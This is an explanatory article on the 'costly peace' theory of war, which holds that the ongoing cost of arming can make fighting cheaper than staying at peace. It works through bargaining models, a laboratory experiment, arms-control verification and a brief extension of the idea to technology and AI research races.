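# Costly peace and the ending of arms races: how the rising cost of competing can make states accept risk

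## What a costly peace is and where the idea came from

In international relations theory, costly peace is the idea that two states may go to war because remaining at peace, but armed against each other year after year, would cost them more than fighting. In 2022 three researchers suggested that the same reasoning could apply to a race to develop a technology. To end the expense of racing, a government might deploy the technology before anyone understands its dangers.

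The idea grew out of the bargaining theory of war, which treats war as a failure to reach a deal that both sides would have preferred to fighting.

### The puzzle

War destroys lives and wealth. The two sides could in principle avoid these losses by agreeing beforehand on the likely outcome, such as who will hold a province, so why do they fight? *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) illustrates this puzzle with two players who have to divide $100. They keep whatever split they agree on. If they fight, each pays $20 and has an even chance of taking the whole $100, so fighting is worth $30 to each on average (half of $100, less the $20). Every split from $31 and $69 to $69 and $31 leaves both better off than fighting, so two rational players ought to agree on one of these splits.

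In the general version, state A wins a war against state B with probability p, and the war costs them c<sub>A</sub> and c<sub>B</sub>, measured as shares of what they are disputing. War is then worth p − c<sub>A</sub> to A and 1 − p − c<sub>B</sub> to B. Any deal that gives A a share between p − c<sub>A</sub> and p + c<sub>B</sub> is better for both than war. The width of that range is c<sub>A</sub> + c<sub>B</sub>, so a more destructive war leaves more room for a deal. Fearon needed to assume that the states can divide the thing in dispute, that neither likes gambling for its own sake, and that there is one true probability of victory even if the two sides estimate it differently. He thought none of these assumptions was especially strong.

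To explain a war, one therefore has to say what stopped the deal, not only that a state hoped to gain more than it spent. Fearon found two convincing answers. The first is that states have private information about their own strength and resolve, and they have reason to exaggerate both because a state that looks stronger gets better terms. A rival therefore cannot learn the truth by asking. The second is a commitment problem, in which a mutually better deal fails because one side would later gain by breaking it and no higher authority can enforce it.

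### When peace is not free

In Fearon's example, the players pay nothing to keep the deal, since they need no garrisons, fleets or inspectors. Coe (2012), in *Economic Origins of War and Peace*, pointed out that the theory's founding models all share this feature. In these models, peace is cheaper than war by assumption, and nobody had established this as fact. Coe granted that the simplification had been useful because it made the puzzle as stark as possible, but he thought it was a serious flaw.

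Some evidence suggests he was right to worry. Coe and Dalton (2023) estimate that between 1960 and 2008 arming cost the world far more than war did. Wars are ruinous but very rare, whereas almost every state arms almost all the time. The estimate shows that a theory that assumes peace is free leaves out the larger of the two costs. It does not show that any particular pair of rivals would have saved money by fighting, because the worldwide total includes many states that had no war in prospect.

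Coe calls peace costly when one or both sides take measures short of war that destroy value they could have enjoyed. Arming is the obvious example, because a soldier may protect or enlarge his country's share of the disputed goods but adds nothing to the total. Coe describes two other ways value is lost. Outsiders may impose sanctions or withhold rewards until the rivals change something. One side may also take tribute from the other, which wastes wealth because people produce less when they expect to lose what they produce.

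Suppose that, in the $100 example, each player has to spend $25 on guards to keep its share safe, and that winning a fight would remove the need for guards. Peace now leaves $50 to divide, while a fight leaves $60 on average. Each player still wants at least $30, and no division of $50 can give that to both. They fight, although neither has bluffed or is growing stronger. In general, when peace is expected to cost more than war, that alone is enough to cause war.

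Coe argues that the puzzle about war applies equally to costly peace, and that Fearon's answers also explain why the players do not both dismiss their guards. Rivals who cannot trust each other's promises, or cannot see each other's strength, will waste something by arming or by fighting, and they fight when fighting wastes less. So mistrust alone does not fully explain a war. A full explanation must also include why the rivals did not keep arming instead.

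When peace is costly enough, both sides can expect to gain from a war, whereas in the older models war always leaves at least one side worse off than peace would. Outsiders who make fighting more costly, for instance by threatening sanctions, may prevent a war and still leave the rivals worse off if they do nothing about the cost of the peace. Coe did not develop these conclusions into policy advice, and there is good reason for caution. The models treat each state as a single person who receives all the benefits and bears all the costs. Fearon noted that leaders may enjoy the benefits of a war while soldiers and citizens bear its costs, so a war that counts as a saving in the model may not be one for the people who fight it.

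### A short history of the idea

The idea is much older than the models. In *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795), Kant proposed that states should in time abolish their standing armies. He argued that a standing army threatens the neighbours, who enlarge their own armies in response, and that this competition has no natural limit. Eventually the burden of peace becomes, in the English translation titled *Perpetual Peace*, "more oppressive than that of a short war", and a state attacks to escape it. Kant's argument already contains most of the later theory, including the growth of the cost over time. The word "short" matters because a government that expects a short war and gets a long one has underestimated the burden of war in making this comparison.

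Powell (1993), in *Guns, Butter, and Anarchy*, modeled how a state could weigh the two burdens, which Kant had not explained. In each period, two states divide their resources between arms and consumption they value, and each decides whether to attack. The more a state spends on arms, the less it can consume. Powell's main results concern the conditions under which neither state attacks, so the article is chiefly a theory of armed peace.

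In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) later considered how the model can lead to war. A state can deter its rival indefinitely by spending heavily on its forces in every period, or it can attack and, if it wins, consume what it would have spent on deterrence, the "peace dividend". If deterrence is expensive enough relative to fighting, the state may prefer to attack. Powell's illustration is a letter that President Eisenhower wrote in 1953 to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles. Eisenhower apparently believed that the United States could deter the Soviet Union, but he feared that paying for deterrence indefinitely would "either drive us to war" or lead to some form of dictatorship at home. The United States nevertheless continued to pay for deterrence.

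Slantchev found, in a model of how states mobilize forces during a crisis, that keeping a peaceful status quo can be rather expensive, contrary to what most modellers had assumed. *The Armed Peace* (Leventoğlu and Slantchev 2006) already listed the "cost of peace" separately among the rationalist theories of war. Coe, who credited these predecessors at length, named the mechanism "costly peace" and argued that it deserved the same standing as the two established explanations. He also complained, fairly, that nobody had shown the mechanism to be behind a real war.

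The idea has since become part of more general theory. Fearon (2018), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy*, built a model in which a state that arms to deter its rival makes peace less valuable to itself, which in turn affects the competition.

### Three motives for acting first

A state that starts a war on purpose may do so for quite different reasons, and the remedies differ too.

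A preemptive attack, in the strict sense, comes from fear that the rival is about to strike. Fearon compares the situation to two gunslingers who each prefer peace to a duel but would most like to shoot the other in the back. The danger depends on how much a side gains by striking first. If striking first raised a player's chance of winning the $100 from 50 to 75 per cent, each could expect $55 from a surprise attack, and no split gives both players that much. July 1914 is the usual example, since many European leaders then believed strongly in the advantage of attacking first. Fearon doubts that this belief alone caused the war, because the leaders had lived at peace with the same weapons before that summer and concern about the first strike arose only late in the crisis. He thinks it more likely that the belief narrowed the range of workable deals, which made other problems harder to solve.

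In a preventive war, a state attacks because it expects the balance of power to shift against it and wants to fight while its chances are still good. In Fearon's analysis, the declining state fears the terms it will have to accept in peacetime once its rival is stronger, even if it never expects the rival to attack. The rival cannot credibly promise to keep offering today's terms. If the rising state's chance of victory goes from p<sub>1</sub> now to p<sub>2</sub> in the next period, the declining state B attacks when δp<sub>2</sub> − p<sub>1</sub> > c<sub>B</sub>(1 − δ)<sup>2</sup>, where δ, a number between 0 and 1, measures how much the states care about the future. Roughly, the expected loss of power has to be large compared with the cost of the war. Fearon's example is the 1991 war over Kuwait. An Iraq that controlled the region's oil would have had a strong bargaining position in every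 later negotiation, even though it was never going to invade the United States.

A state may want to stop paying for deterrence even when deterrence is working and the balance of power is steady, because it has to keep paying every year to stay just as safe. It need not face an imminent attack or be in decline. Coe's example is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. He argues that the United States was containing Iraq effectively with sanctions, inspections and forces stationed nearby, but gave up containment because it had come to look more expensive than a war.

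Real decisions mix these motives. Eisenhower complained about the cost of deterrence while he was considering whether to attack before the Soviet Union had a large nuclear force, which is a preventive motive. The distinction still matters because a treaty that froze two arsenals at their present size would greatly reassure a state that feared decline, but would do very little for one that could not afford its present arsenal.

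Writers often use "preemptive" loosely for all three. In a modern English version of Kant's essay, other states may feel compelled to make a "pre-emptive attack" on a state that has piled up treasure, although they mostly fear what the money could buy later. Writers on technology use the word even more loosely, for almost any step a state takes to forestall a rival.

### From arms races to research races

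In an arms race, rival states enlarge or improve their forces in response to each other. Most of the expense is in producing weapons and maintaining the people who use them, and, as Kant saw, the race has no obvious stopping point. In a research race, rivals compete to master a technology first, and they put most of their effort into research rather than producing weapons. This kind of race can end, because one side may succeed. One kind often follows the other, as with nuclear weapons, which were a research problem before they became a production programme.

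In both arms races and research races, a state bears a cost of competing, which is what it gives up in each period to stay in the race, whether money, labour, growth or political support. In an arms race, the drastic way to end this cost is war. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) suggested a counterpart for research races, including those over artificial intelligence. If competing took enough effort, a state might try to end the race by deploying the technology despite the risk of an accident that would harm both rivals and perhaps everyone else. They offered this as a possibility to explore and did not derive it, since their model of a technology race leaves out the cost of effort.

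They thought a costly peace could happen only under two conditions. First, a state must be able to efficiently turn a large share of its national resources into research progress, since otherwise it has little reason to spend so much that it runs into difficulty. Second, it must have no tolerable alternative to the race, such as investing in another technology or seeking strategic advantage by other means.

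Stafford and colleagues expected both conditions to hold only rarely. A country cannot easily shift much of its economy to research, and a government that faces ruinous costs in one field will usually prefer to compete in another. They also found it difficult to name a historical case in which research spending had become unsustainable. When people had complained of the burden, as they did during the changes to metal-clad warships in the nineteenth century and nuclear weapons in the twentieth, they meant the cost of producing arms and maintaining forces. Stafford and colleagues allowed that a state might still invest heavily in research if it saw a new weapons technology as essential to its security, and they left such exceptions to later work.

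## How the cost of arming can exceed the cost of war

In the $100 example, each player had to spend $25 on guards. A fuller account lets the players choose, and must explain why both pay for guards when both would be richer without them. In *Rationalist Theories of War*, Slantchev (2014) explains this with a very small model in which two states, A and B, meet twice.

### Two encounters

At each encounter, the states have a benefit worth 1 to divide, such as a season's revenue from a province. Beforehand, each decides whether to arm, at a cost of k<sub>A</sub> for A and k<sub>B</sub> for B. If both arm, or neither does, each has an even chance of winning a war. A state that arms alone has a better than even chance. The states then settle or fight. If they settle, they share equally whatever they save by not fighting, and they meet again later. If they fight, the war costs them c<sub>A</sub>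 and c<sub>B</sub>, but it removes the loser permanently, and the winner gets the whole benefit at both encounters without arming again.

Slantchev works in symbols, so a numerical example may help. Suppose the states are identical, war costs each of them 0.10, arming costs each 0.15, and a state that arms alone wins with probability 0.8. The example starts with the second encounter, when no future remains to fight over. The states therefore settle, and each receives a share equal to its chance of winning, minus what it spent on arms. The table shows the results, with A's payoff first.

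| | B arms | B does not arm |
|---|---|---|
| A arms | 0.35, 0.35 | 0.65, 0.20 |
| A does not arm | 0.20, 0.65 | 0.50, 0.50 |

A does better by arming if B arms (0.35 rather than 0.20) and also if B does not (0.65 rather than 0.50). The same is true of B. So both arm and get 0.35 each, although each would have had 0.50 if they could have trusted each other to stay unarmed.

At the first encounter, both states can foresee this. If they settle now, they will settle again later, and each will get 0.35 twice, or 0.70 in all. If they fight now, each has an even chance of enjoying the benefit twice, worth 1 on average. Each pays 0.15 for arms, only once, and 0.10 for the war, which leaves an expected 0.75, so both prefer to fight. If arming cost only 0.05, peace would be worth 0.90 to each and war 0.85, and they would settle. The two cases have the same balance of power and the same cost of war,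 and differ only in the cost of staying armed.

The states need not be identical for this to happen. If they settle twice, they have 2 to share and they pay k<sub>A</sub> + k<sub>B</sub> for arms twice. If they fight at the start, the survivor still has 2 to enjoy, the two have paid for arms once, and the war has destroyed c<sub>A</sub> + c<sub>B</sub>. They pay for the first round of arms in either case, so the choice comes down to the second round of arms against the war. War leaves more value when

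k<sub>A</sub> + k<sub>B</sub> > c<sub>A</sub> + c<sub>B</sub>.

Each state will refuse a deal that is worth less to it than fighting. When the inequality holds, the minimums that A and B will accept add up to more than peace can provide, so no division satisfies both. In Fearon's model, the range of workable deals was c<sub>A</sub> + c<sub>B</sub> wide. Here, at the first encounter, it is only c<sub>A</sub> + c<sub>B</sub> − k<sub>A</sub> − k<sub>B</sub> wide, and it disappears when arms become as expensive as war.

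Slantchev gives a separate condition for each state because he fixes the terms of the settlement in advance. A prefers war when k<sub>A</sub> > c<sub>B</sub>, and B prefers it when k<sub>B</sub> > c<sub>A</sub>. If the states can choose other terms, a state with low arming costs can give up part of its share to keep a rival with high arming costs at peace, so all that matters is whether their combined arming costs exceed their combined war costs.

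Arming can also be so expensive that states have no reason to fight a war to avoid its cost. In the example, arming when its rival does not raises a state's chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.8, so arming is worth at most 0.30 at the second encounter. At any higher price, neither state would arm there, so a war would not save them any spending on arms. The cost of arming can therefore lead to war only if it is between 0.10 and 0.30, because below 0.10 peace is no worse than war.

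Coe applies the same condition to sanctions and tribute as to arms. He counts any burden of peace that will remain after the fighting, such as an army that the winner still has to keep, as a cost of war. If peace costs less than war, its costs cannot cause a war by themselves, though they may aggravate a dispute that has another cause.

### Why a longer future favours war

Slantchev stops at two encounters. The sum is easy to extend to any number n, as an illustration that goes beyond his model. With identical states, settling every time gives each of them n/2 − nk, because it pays for arms n times. Fighting at once gives each n/2 − k − c. War is therefore better when

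(n − 1)k > c.

The left side is the cost of all the arms the state would still have to buy after the first encounter. The table shows what each state can expect when war costs 0.10.

| Encounters | Cost of arming | Peace | War at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 1.35 | 1.35 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 1.80 | 1.85 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 4.50 | 4.85 |

A state pays for a war once but pays for an armed peace repeatedly. Even a small yearly burden will therefore exceed the cost of a war if the rivalry lasts long enough and the state cares about the distant future. For example, arms that are cheap enough for peace over two encounters can be too expensive over four. The state also gains nothing by delaying the war, because it would have to buy another round of arms before fighting it.

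Real states do not know how many encounters lie ahead, and they care less about later ones. McBride and Skaperdas (2014), in *Conflict, settlement, and the shadow of the future*, allow for both with a rivalry that has no fixed end. Write E for what the two sides together spend on arms in each period, D for what a war destroys, and δ, as before, for how much they care about the next period compared with this one. In their model the rivals fight when

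δ > D / (D + E).

If a war would destroy twice as much as the rivals spend on arms in a period, they fight when δ is above two thirds. This threshold is higher when war is more destructive and lower when arms are more expensive.

This reverses a familiar result about repeated dealings. Two parties who expect to meet again often have good reason to cooperate, because each can punish the other later for cheating. In McBride and Skaperdas's model, the loser of a war cannot punish anyone. The future matters only because the winner of a war gains a lasting prize, while rivals who stay at peace must keep paying for arms. McBride and Skaperdas consider the two results compatible because they apply to different situations. Where courts or trustworthy agreements are possible, they expect people who value the future to invest more in building them.

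When arming costs more than war, states can choose to fight even if neither is in decline. In principle, a large enough loan could avert a preventive war by letting one rival compensate the other in advance. A loan doesn't help here because a transfer only changes who gets what, and peace still leaves the two sides with less in total than war.

McBride and Skaperdas also let the rivals choose how much to arm, and find that the effect becomes stronger. A state that cares more about the future values winning more, so it arms more, which makes peace still more expensive. If a war destroys half of one period's benefit, a rise in δ from 0.90 to 0.95 roughly doubles the value of the prize, from 9.5 to 19.5 periods' worth of benefit, and spending on arms rises in proportion.

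The assumption that one war permanently removes the loser is extreme, but the argument also works with a weaker one. Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2000), in *Conflict without Misperceptions or Incomplete Information*, had already shown that war can be worthwhile when success today makes a state more likely to succeed tomorrow. The rivals have a short-term reason to settle, since a settlement destroys nothing, but they must weigh this against an advantage that compounds, as when the winner of a border war uses the captured land to fund its next campaign.

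### Whether an armed peace can last

In Slantchev's model, states arm to get better terms in a negotiation. *Self-enforcing peace agreements that preserve the status quo* (Garfinkel and Syropoulos 2021) distinguishes this from arming to deter an attack, where the state only wants to keep what it has. In Powell's 1993 model, states arm to deter. They do not bargain, and their rivalry has no last period, so they never stop paying for arms.

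Where Powell's conditions for peace hold, both states prefer the same peaceful outcome to any other peaceful outcome they could sustain. The cost of arming lowers the value of peace in his model too, but permanent arms spending does not make war inevitable. If each state can deter the other at a cost that both prefer to fighting, they can keep paying it indefinitely.

This result depends partly on the order of moves. Powell's states take turns, so each chooses its forces knowing that the other can respond before it can change them again. In Jackson and Morelli's *Strategic Militarization, Deterrence and Wars* (2007), the states choose at the same time. They then see each other's forces, and either may attack. The winner takes over the loser's country and receives part of its future income.

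Whether the states then fight depends on the cost of war. If it is overwhelmingly high, they never fight. If it is very low, they attack each other even when evenly matched, to avoid paying for arms in future. Since neither state has an advantage to exploit or a decline to fear, the costly-peace motive alone explains these attacks.

Between these extremes, peace may last a long time but always has some chance of breaking down. If both states kept equal forces and neither attacked, one could save money by trimming its army slightly, because the other's slight advantage would not justify an expensive war. Equal forces are therefore unstable, and each state has to vary how much it arms so that its rival cannot predict it. Some states arm heavily and attack weak neighbours, others arm lightly and risk being attacked, and others arm just enough to discourage attack. War occurs when a heavily armed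 state meets a lightly armed one.

Jackson and Morelli conclude that war must come eventually if a state can still adjust any part of its forces after its rival has responded. Powell's model seems more accurate for battleships or missile silos, which take years to build in plain view, while Jackson and Morelli's seems more accurate for forces that a government can enlarge quickly. Garfinkel and Syropoulos point out that Fearon's 2018 model gives a steady armed peace even when the states choose their arms levels at the same time, provided that they have issues to dispute besides who owns the territory. The cost of arming can make peace worse than war, but these models differ on whether it makes peace fragile before that point.

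Jackson and Morelli's payoffs also allow a rough check on how expensive peace would have to be. Take two equal states, each with an income of 1 per year, which spend a share m on arms. Suppose that after a war the winner no longer needs arms, but that conquest permanently wastes a share w of the loser's income. Each state then gains from war when

δ(m − w/2) / (1 − δ) > c,

where c is the cost of the war to each state. Garfinkel and Syropoulos (2019), in *On Trade and the Stability of (Armed) Peace*, put world military spending in 2017 at 2.2 per cent of output. With m = 0.022 and δ = 0.95, and if conquest wastes nothing, all future arms together are worth about 42 per cent of one year's income. A war that cost each side less than that would pay. But if conquest permanently wasted even 4.4 per cent of the loser's income, m − w/2 would be zero, and war could not pay however cheap the fighting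 was. At ordinary levels of military spending, then, the mechanism needs a war that is both cheap and clean. It becomes much more plausible when a rivalry takes a tenth of national income, or when a strong state expects to defeat a weak one quickly.

Trade makes arming less likely to cost more than war. In Garfinkel and Syropoulos's 2019 model, war cuts off trade between the rivals, so its cost includes the lost gains from that trade. If those gains are large enough, the armed peace is stable whatever the rivals' relative size. If they are smaller, peace is most at risk between rivals of similar size, because they push each other to arm more heavily and so would save the most by fighting.

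### A laboratory test

To test whether people respond to this incentive, McBride and Skaperdas ran an experiment with 72 students at the University of California, Los Angeles, in three sessions of 24. The instructions did not mention war. In each match, two students had 100 points to share in every round, and each chose once between "split" and "flip". Whatever they chose, both lost 30 points in the first round, which represented the cost of arming.

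If both chose to split, each received 50 of the 100 points and paid the fee of 30, for a net gain of 20 in every round. If either chose to flip, the computer picked a winner at random. Conflict destroyed 30 points and both still paid the fee in the first round, so the winner gained 40 and the loser lost 30. In any later round, the winner received all 100 points without a fee, and the loser received nothing.

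McBride and Skaperdas set the chance that a match would continue after each round at zero, one half or three quarters, and told the students the chance before they chose. With no later rounds, a split was worth 20 points to each student and a flip 5. At one half, a split was worth 40 and a flip 55, and at three quarters the values were 80 and 155. By the formula above, a student who cared only about average winnings should have flipped whenever the chance of another round exceeded one third.

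| Chance of another round | Students choosing to flip | Matches in which both split |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27% | 51% |
| 0.5 | 63% | 13% |
| 0.75 | 66% | 8% |

The students made 384 choices at each setting, and the jump between no future and some future is far too large to be due to chance. Since either student could force a conflict, settlements fell even faster than individual choices to settle. Many students seem to have understood the reasoning. Fifty-two of the 72 said afterwards that they had flipped more as the future grew longer and explained why. Of these, 35 had followed the predicted pattern exactly, compared with 4 of the other 20. McBride and Skaperdas warn that the question may have suggested the answer.

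The evidence for a gradual effect is weaker. When the setting rose from one half to three quarters, the advantage of flipping rose from 15 points to 75, but the students hardly flipped more often. The rate climbed clearly at each step, from 22 to 51 to 73 per cent, only in the session that went through the settings in rising order. McBride and Skaperdas had made no prediction for the change from one half to three quarters, because cautious students might still prefer a certain 40 points to a gamble worth 55. Students also flipped more than a quarter of the time when flipping was plainly a bad bet, so some of the conflict had nothing to do with saving on future fees.

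The experiment shows that people will fight to escape a recurring cost when someone tells them the cost, the odds and the prize. It cannot show that governments face such choices. The students could not reduce the fee or negotiate a different split, and a single coin toss settled the dispute permanently.

A longer future can also lead to war because states that expect to lose bargaining power have more to fear. Tingley (2011), in *The Dark Side of the Future*, tested this theory of preventive war in a game with no arming cost, and a greater chance that the game would continue still made conflict more likely. Evidence that far-sighted states fight more often would therefore not be enough to show whether they wanted to save money on arms or to forestall a decline.

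Smith and colleagues (2014), in *The Costs of Conflict*, questioned the assumption that war is equally destructive however heavily the rivals are armed. They argued that larger arsenals usually make wars more destructive, and that cooperation is more likely in models that account for this. In Slantchev's model, if every unit spent on arms also added a unit to the damage of war, higher arming costs would not bring two rivals closer to fighting. The objection is serious for nuclear arsenals, because the most expensive rivalry of the twentieth century was also the one in which war would have been most destructive.

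### Whether the belligerents come out ahead

In the example with an arming cost of 0.15, each state expects 0.70 from peace and 0.75 from war. This fits Coe's conclusion that both states may gain from a war of this kind. Under the other rationalist explanations, one side always has reason to regret the war as soon as it starts. In a preventive war, that side is the state that was about to become stronger, and in a war over private information, it is the state that finds its enemy stronger than it thought.

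The same figures illustrate Coe's point about outsiders who raise the cost of war without changing the cost of peace. If outsiders threaten sanctions that raise the cost of war from 0.10 to 0.16, the value of war falls to 0.69 and the states keep the peace. Each then has 0.70, less than the 0.75 it expected from fighting before the threat.

Coe's conclusion follows from the premises, but it depends on states being indifferent to risk, as these models usually assume. The 0.75 is the average of the winner's 1.75 and the loser's −0.25, and the loser also ceases to exist as a rival. Each side therefore accepts an even chance of ruin for an average gain of 0.05. Coe recognises that for a state that dislikes risk, this uncertainty is itself a cost of war. If his condition includes that cost, many wars that appear less costly than peace will not meet it.

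The calculation also covers only the two belligerents. Coe suggests that some of these wars may be in the world's interest, but his condition cannot establish this because it omits the costs to other countries, such as neighbours that take in refugees and countries that lose a trading partner. A war could save each belligerent 0.05 and cost a third country far more.

The case for war also depends heavily on whether victory is decisive. Suppose that war settles matters only with probability q, and that otherwise both states survive and have to arm again. With two encounters, war is then better only if qk > c. If arming costs 0.15 and war costs 0.10, q must be above two thirds. Coe's model of the Iraq war likewise requires a substantial chance that the United States will win completely and so end the costs of containment. A victor with other enemies may have to keep most of its army anyway,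 and one that has to occupy the defeated country may simply replace the yearly cost of arming with a yearly cost of occupation.

Trager (2024), in *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, finds that when states will fight in any case, a greater advantage for the attacker leaves them better off, because wars become shorter and more decisive and the states spend less on arms. Weapons that favour the attacker can therefore lower the cost of war while making deterrence harder.

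The greatest practical difficulty is that leaders may get this comparison wrong. If they expect a war to cost 0.10 and it costs 0.30, they will give up a peace worth 0.70 for a war worth 0.55. They may also be wrong about who will win. Slantchev describes how rivals can fight because each overestimates its own strength. In the case where arming costs only 0.05, peace is better. But if each state believes its chance of winning is 60 per cent, each expects 1.05 from war and only 0.90 from peace. They then fight a war that is worth 0.85 to each on average, and both governments could sincerely say they did so because peace was too expensive.

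An underestimate does not always correct itself once fighting has begun. Slantchev notes that states make the same comparison throughout a war, and that what they do during it can raise the cost of peace. A government that borrows heavily may have to repay its debts if it makes peace but expect to repudiate them if it is defeated, so it will demand more generous terms before it stops fighting. The First World War offers a related example. Once the armies had settled into the trenches, nearly everyone could see that the costs were terrible and that the two sides had become evenly matched. McBride and Skaperdas suggest that each side fought on because it could still hope to dominate the other for a long time afterwards.

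## Why rivals keep paying and why the cost grows

In Slantchev's two-encounter model, each state arms no matter what its rival does, and both end up poorer than if neither had armed. Real governments can at least try to negotiate limits on arms. Treaties that do this have been rare throughout history, even though two states that would each save money by disarming have good reason to sign one.

### Why rivals do not agree to disarm

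Arms races are usually explained by the fear of cheating. Each government knows that if it stopped building weapons, its rival could continue in secret and soon demand better terms, so neither stops. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, consider this explanation incomplete because it doesn't account for why states refuse inspections. If each state let enough of its rival's inspectors look for weapons wherever they liked, they would detect cheating at once and neither side would need to trust the other.

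In their model, state A watches while state B may arm. In each period, B can spend k on an attempt to acquire new arms, which succeeds with probability λ. If the attempt fails, A detects it with probability τ. Under a treaty, A rewards B for not arming and withdraws the reward if it catches B cheating. B keeps its word when

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k.

Here S is the most A can offer, which is everything the two states save by having a treaty. G is how much better off B would be with the new arms than under the punishment for cheating. The left side is the reward B stands to lose, multiplied by the chance of losing it, and the right side is B's temptation to cheat.

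Suppose S is 20, G is 40 and k is 1, with no discounting. If an attempt to arm has a 20 per cent chance of success, the temptation is worth 7, and A needs to detect only about 19 per cent of failed attempts to deter B from arming. If the chance of success is 40 per cent, the temptation rises to 15, and A needs to detect about 58 per cent. A state that can arm quickly therefore needs closer watching. A state that has promised to have no nuclear weapons also needs closer watching than one that may keep a hundred, because a few hidden warheads would change the balance of power more in the first case.

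If inspectors learned only whether B was arming, the two states could always find a workable treaty, however great the temptation to cheat. With perfect detection, A would respond to cheating as fast as it would to open arming without a treaty, so it would risk nothing by signing.

But inspectors also learn other things, and someone who checks a base for banned missiles may see how to attack it. If A learns enough, it may prefer to use the knowledge in a war or an arms race, so B can safely allow only limited inspection. A treaty is possible only if B can safely allow enough inspection to satisfy A. In the example, suppose that any inspection that detects more than half of failed attempts would also make an attack on B worthwhile. A treaty could then work with the slow-arming state, where inspectors need to detect 19 per cent of failed attempts, but not with the fast-arming one, where they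 need to detect 58 per cent. In an online appendix, Coe and Vaynman extend the model to two states that can both arm, and the main results still hold.

The history of arms control between the world wars fits this argument fairly well. The great powers agreed to limit large warships, which took years to build and were almost impossible to hide, so the treaties needed no inspectors. They made no such agreement on aircraft or armies. Factories could switch quickly from civilian to military aircraft, and conscription gave a country a reserve of trained men, so only inspectors could have checked the limits. Allied inspectors had already done this successfully in Germany, but Britain refused to admit any to its own territory because they would have discovered what the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". The British case does not match the model exactly, because ministers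 worried largely that France, a friendly power, would see that Britain could not honour its guarantee against a German attack. The American case is closer, because officials feared that Japan would learn too much about the defences of the Philippines.

The best evidence comes from the 1987 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up their land-based intermediate-range missiles. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the Americans proposed inspections anywhere at any time, but later decided they could not accept such inspections themselves. In the second round, they proposed monitoring a single production plant with a sensor that could detect whether a departing missile was banned without revealing the design of other missiles. The rivals and the missiles were the same in both rounds, and the safer form of inspection made agreement possible.

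But Soviet politics had also changed. Mikhail Gorbachev had come to power in 1985, and the Soviet leadership now suspected that its generals opposed inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence. According to the New Books Network's summary of *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman's 2026 book, domestic political changes like these can make arms control possible. Earlier scholars treated domestic politics as the main obstacle to arms control. Coe and Vaynman reply that opponents of a treaty can block it only because safe inspections are too weak to relieve their fears of cheating.

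Coe and Vaynman studied three rivalries, including the one between the United States and Iraq, that account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. That figure measures the size of these arms races, and some of their failed negotiations may have had other causes.

The argument also suggests which limits are easiest to agree on. Satellites help because a state can use them to monitor a rival without entering its territory. A neutral inspector could in principle report only whether a state was complying, if both sides trusted it to stay impartial and keep spies out. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran provided for close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but not of military bases, where inspectors might have gathered targets for a later attack. Small capabilities that look civilian are the hardest to limit, and War on the Rocks has applied the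 same warning to agreements on artificial intelligence.

### Whether costly peace is a separate cause

Costly peace may look like another name for the commitment problem if rivals arm because neither can make a binding promise to stay unarmed. Slantchev (2012), in *Borrowed Power*, sees a "lurking commitment problem" behind the costs of arming. Two states that could credibly promise to keep their forces small would be easier to deter and could spend the savings on something else. The promise is not credible because a state that broke it and attacked an unprepared neighbour would probably win.

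Coe and Vaynman's work strengthens this objection by tracing even the shortage of information to a promise that nobody can enforce. In their model, A cannot observe B's arming well because B will not admit enough inspectors, and B refuses because A cannot credibly promise not to exploit what they see.

Coe accepts that a commitment problem can explain why rivals do something costly, but replies that relative cost decides whether they arm or fight. Governments that distrust each other can also impose sanctions, sponsor proxy wars or restrict trade. The founding models of the bargaining theory left these options out, so in those models anything that caused waste always caused war. Coe concludes that such models will predict too many wars.

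The two-encounter model supports Coe, since equally distrustful states settled when arms were cheap and fought when they were expensive. But if the states had been able to make binding promises, they would have disarmed and stayed at peace at either price. Coe is right that cost helps explain war in its own right, but he goes too far in treating costly peace as a third explanation of the same kind as the two older ones. By his own account, it can cause a war only when one of them is also present.

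A fortified border that makes deterrence cheaper could prevent a war between two governments even if they trust each other no more than before and their promises are no more credible. Someone who looked only for a commitment problem would miss why the border worked.

A state can have both the saving motive and the preventive one. In Coe and Vaynman's model, A may fight both to limit the growth of B's power and to avoid the cost of B's arming. Evidence that a government feared its rival's weapons programme therefore does not show which motive mattered more.

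### Why deterrence can become more expensive

The cost of arming was fixed in Slantchev's example, but in Fearon's 2018 model rivalry itself can push it up. Two states choose in each period how much to arm and whether to attack. Arms can deter an attack or be used to take territory, and they also help a state get its way in other disputes.

Suppose A buys arms to deter B. A now has less left to enjoy in peacetime, so peace is worth less to it. The prize for conquering B is as large as before, and includes never having to arm against B again. A is therefore more tempted to attack, and B needs more arms to deter it. That extra spending makes peace worth less to B too, so A needs still more arms to deter B.

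This can happen even when the two states understand each other. In the "security dilemma", states that want only to keep what they have still arm themselves because each is unsure whether the other is aggressive. In Fearon's model, even arms meant purely for defence put pressure on the rival, because the state that bought them has less to lose by giving up peace.

In a simplified example, each state has an income of 100 a year. A state that conquered the other would have 120 a year and need no arms. If the defender spends an amount *a* on arms each year, an all-out surprise attack succeeds with probability 30/(30 + *a*). The states care about the long run, so the cost of the attack itself can be ignored.

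If each state spends 6, an attack has a five-in-six chance of success and is worth 100, the same as peace would be without any spending on arms. But after spending 6, peace is worth only 94, so attack is still the better choice. Reducing the value of an attack to 94 takes 8.3 in arms, which lowers the value of peace to 91.7. Reducing the value of an attack to 91.7 then takes 9.3. The increases get smaller until spending settles at 10, where peace and attack are both worth 90.

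The table shows what happens when attack becomes easier or harder. The number in its first column replaces the 30 in the formula.

| Ease of attack | Arms needed if spending did not reduce the value of peace | Arms actually needed | Left to enjoy in peace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 | 5.4 | 94.6 |
| 30 | 6 | 10 | 90 |
| 40 | 8 | 20 | 80 |
| 50 | 10 | No amount is enough | None: peace fails |

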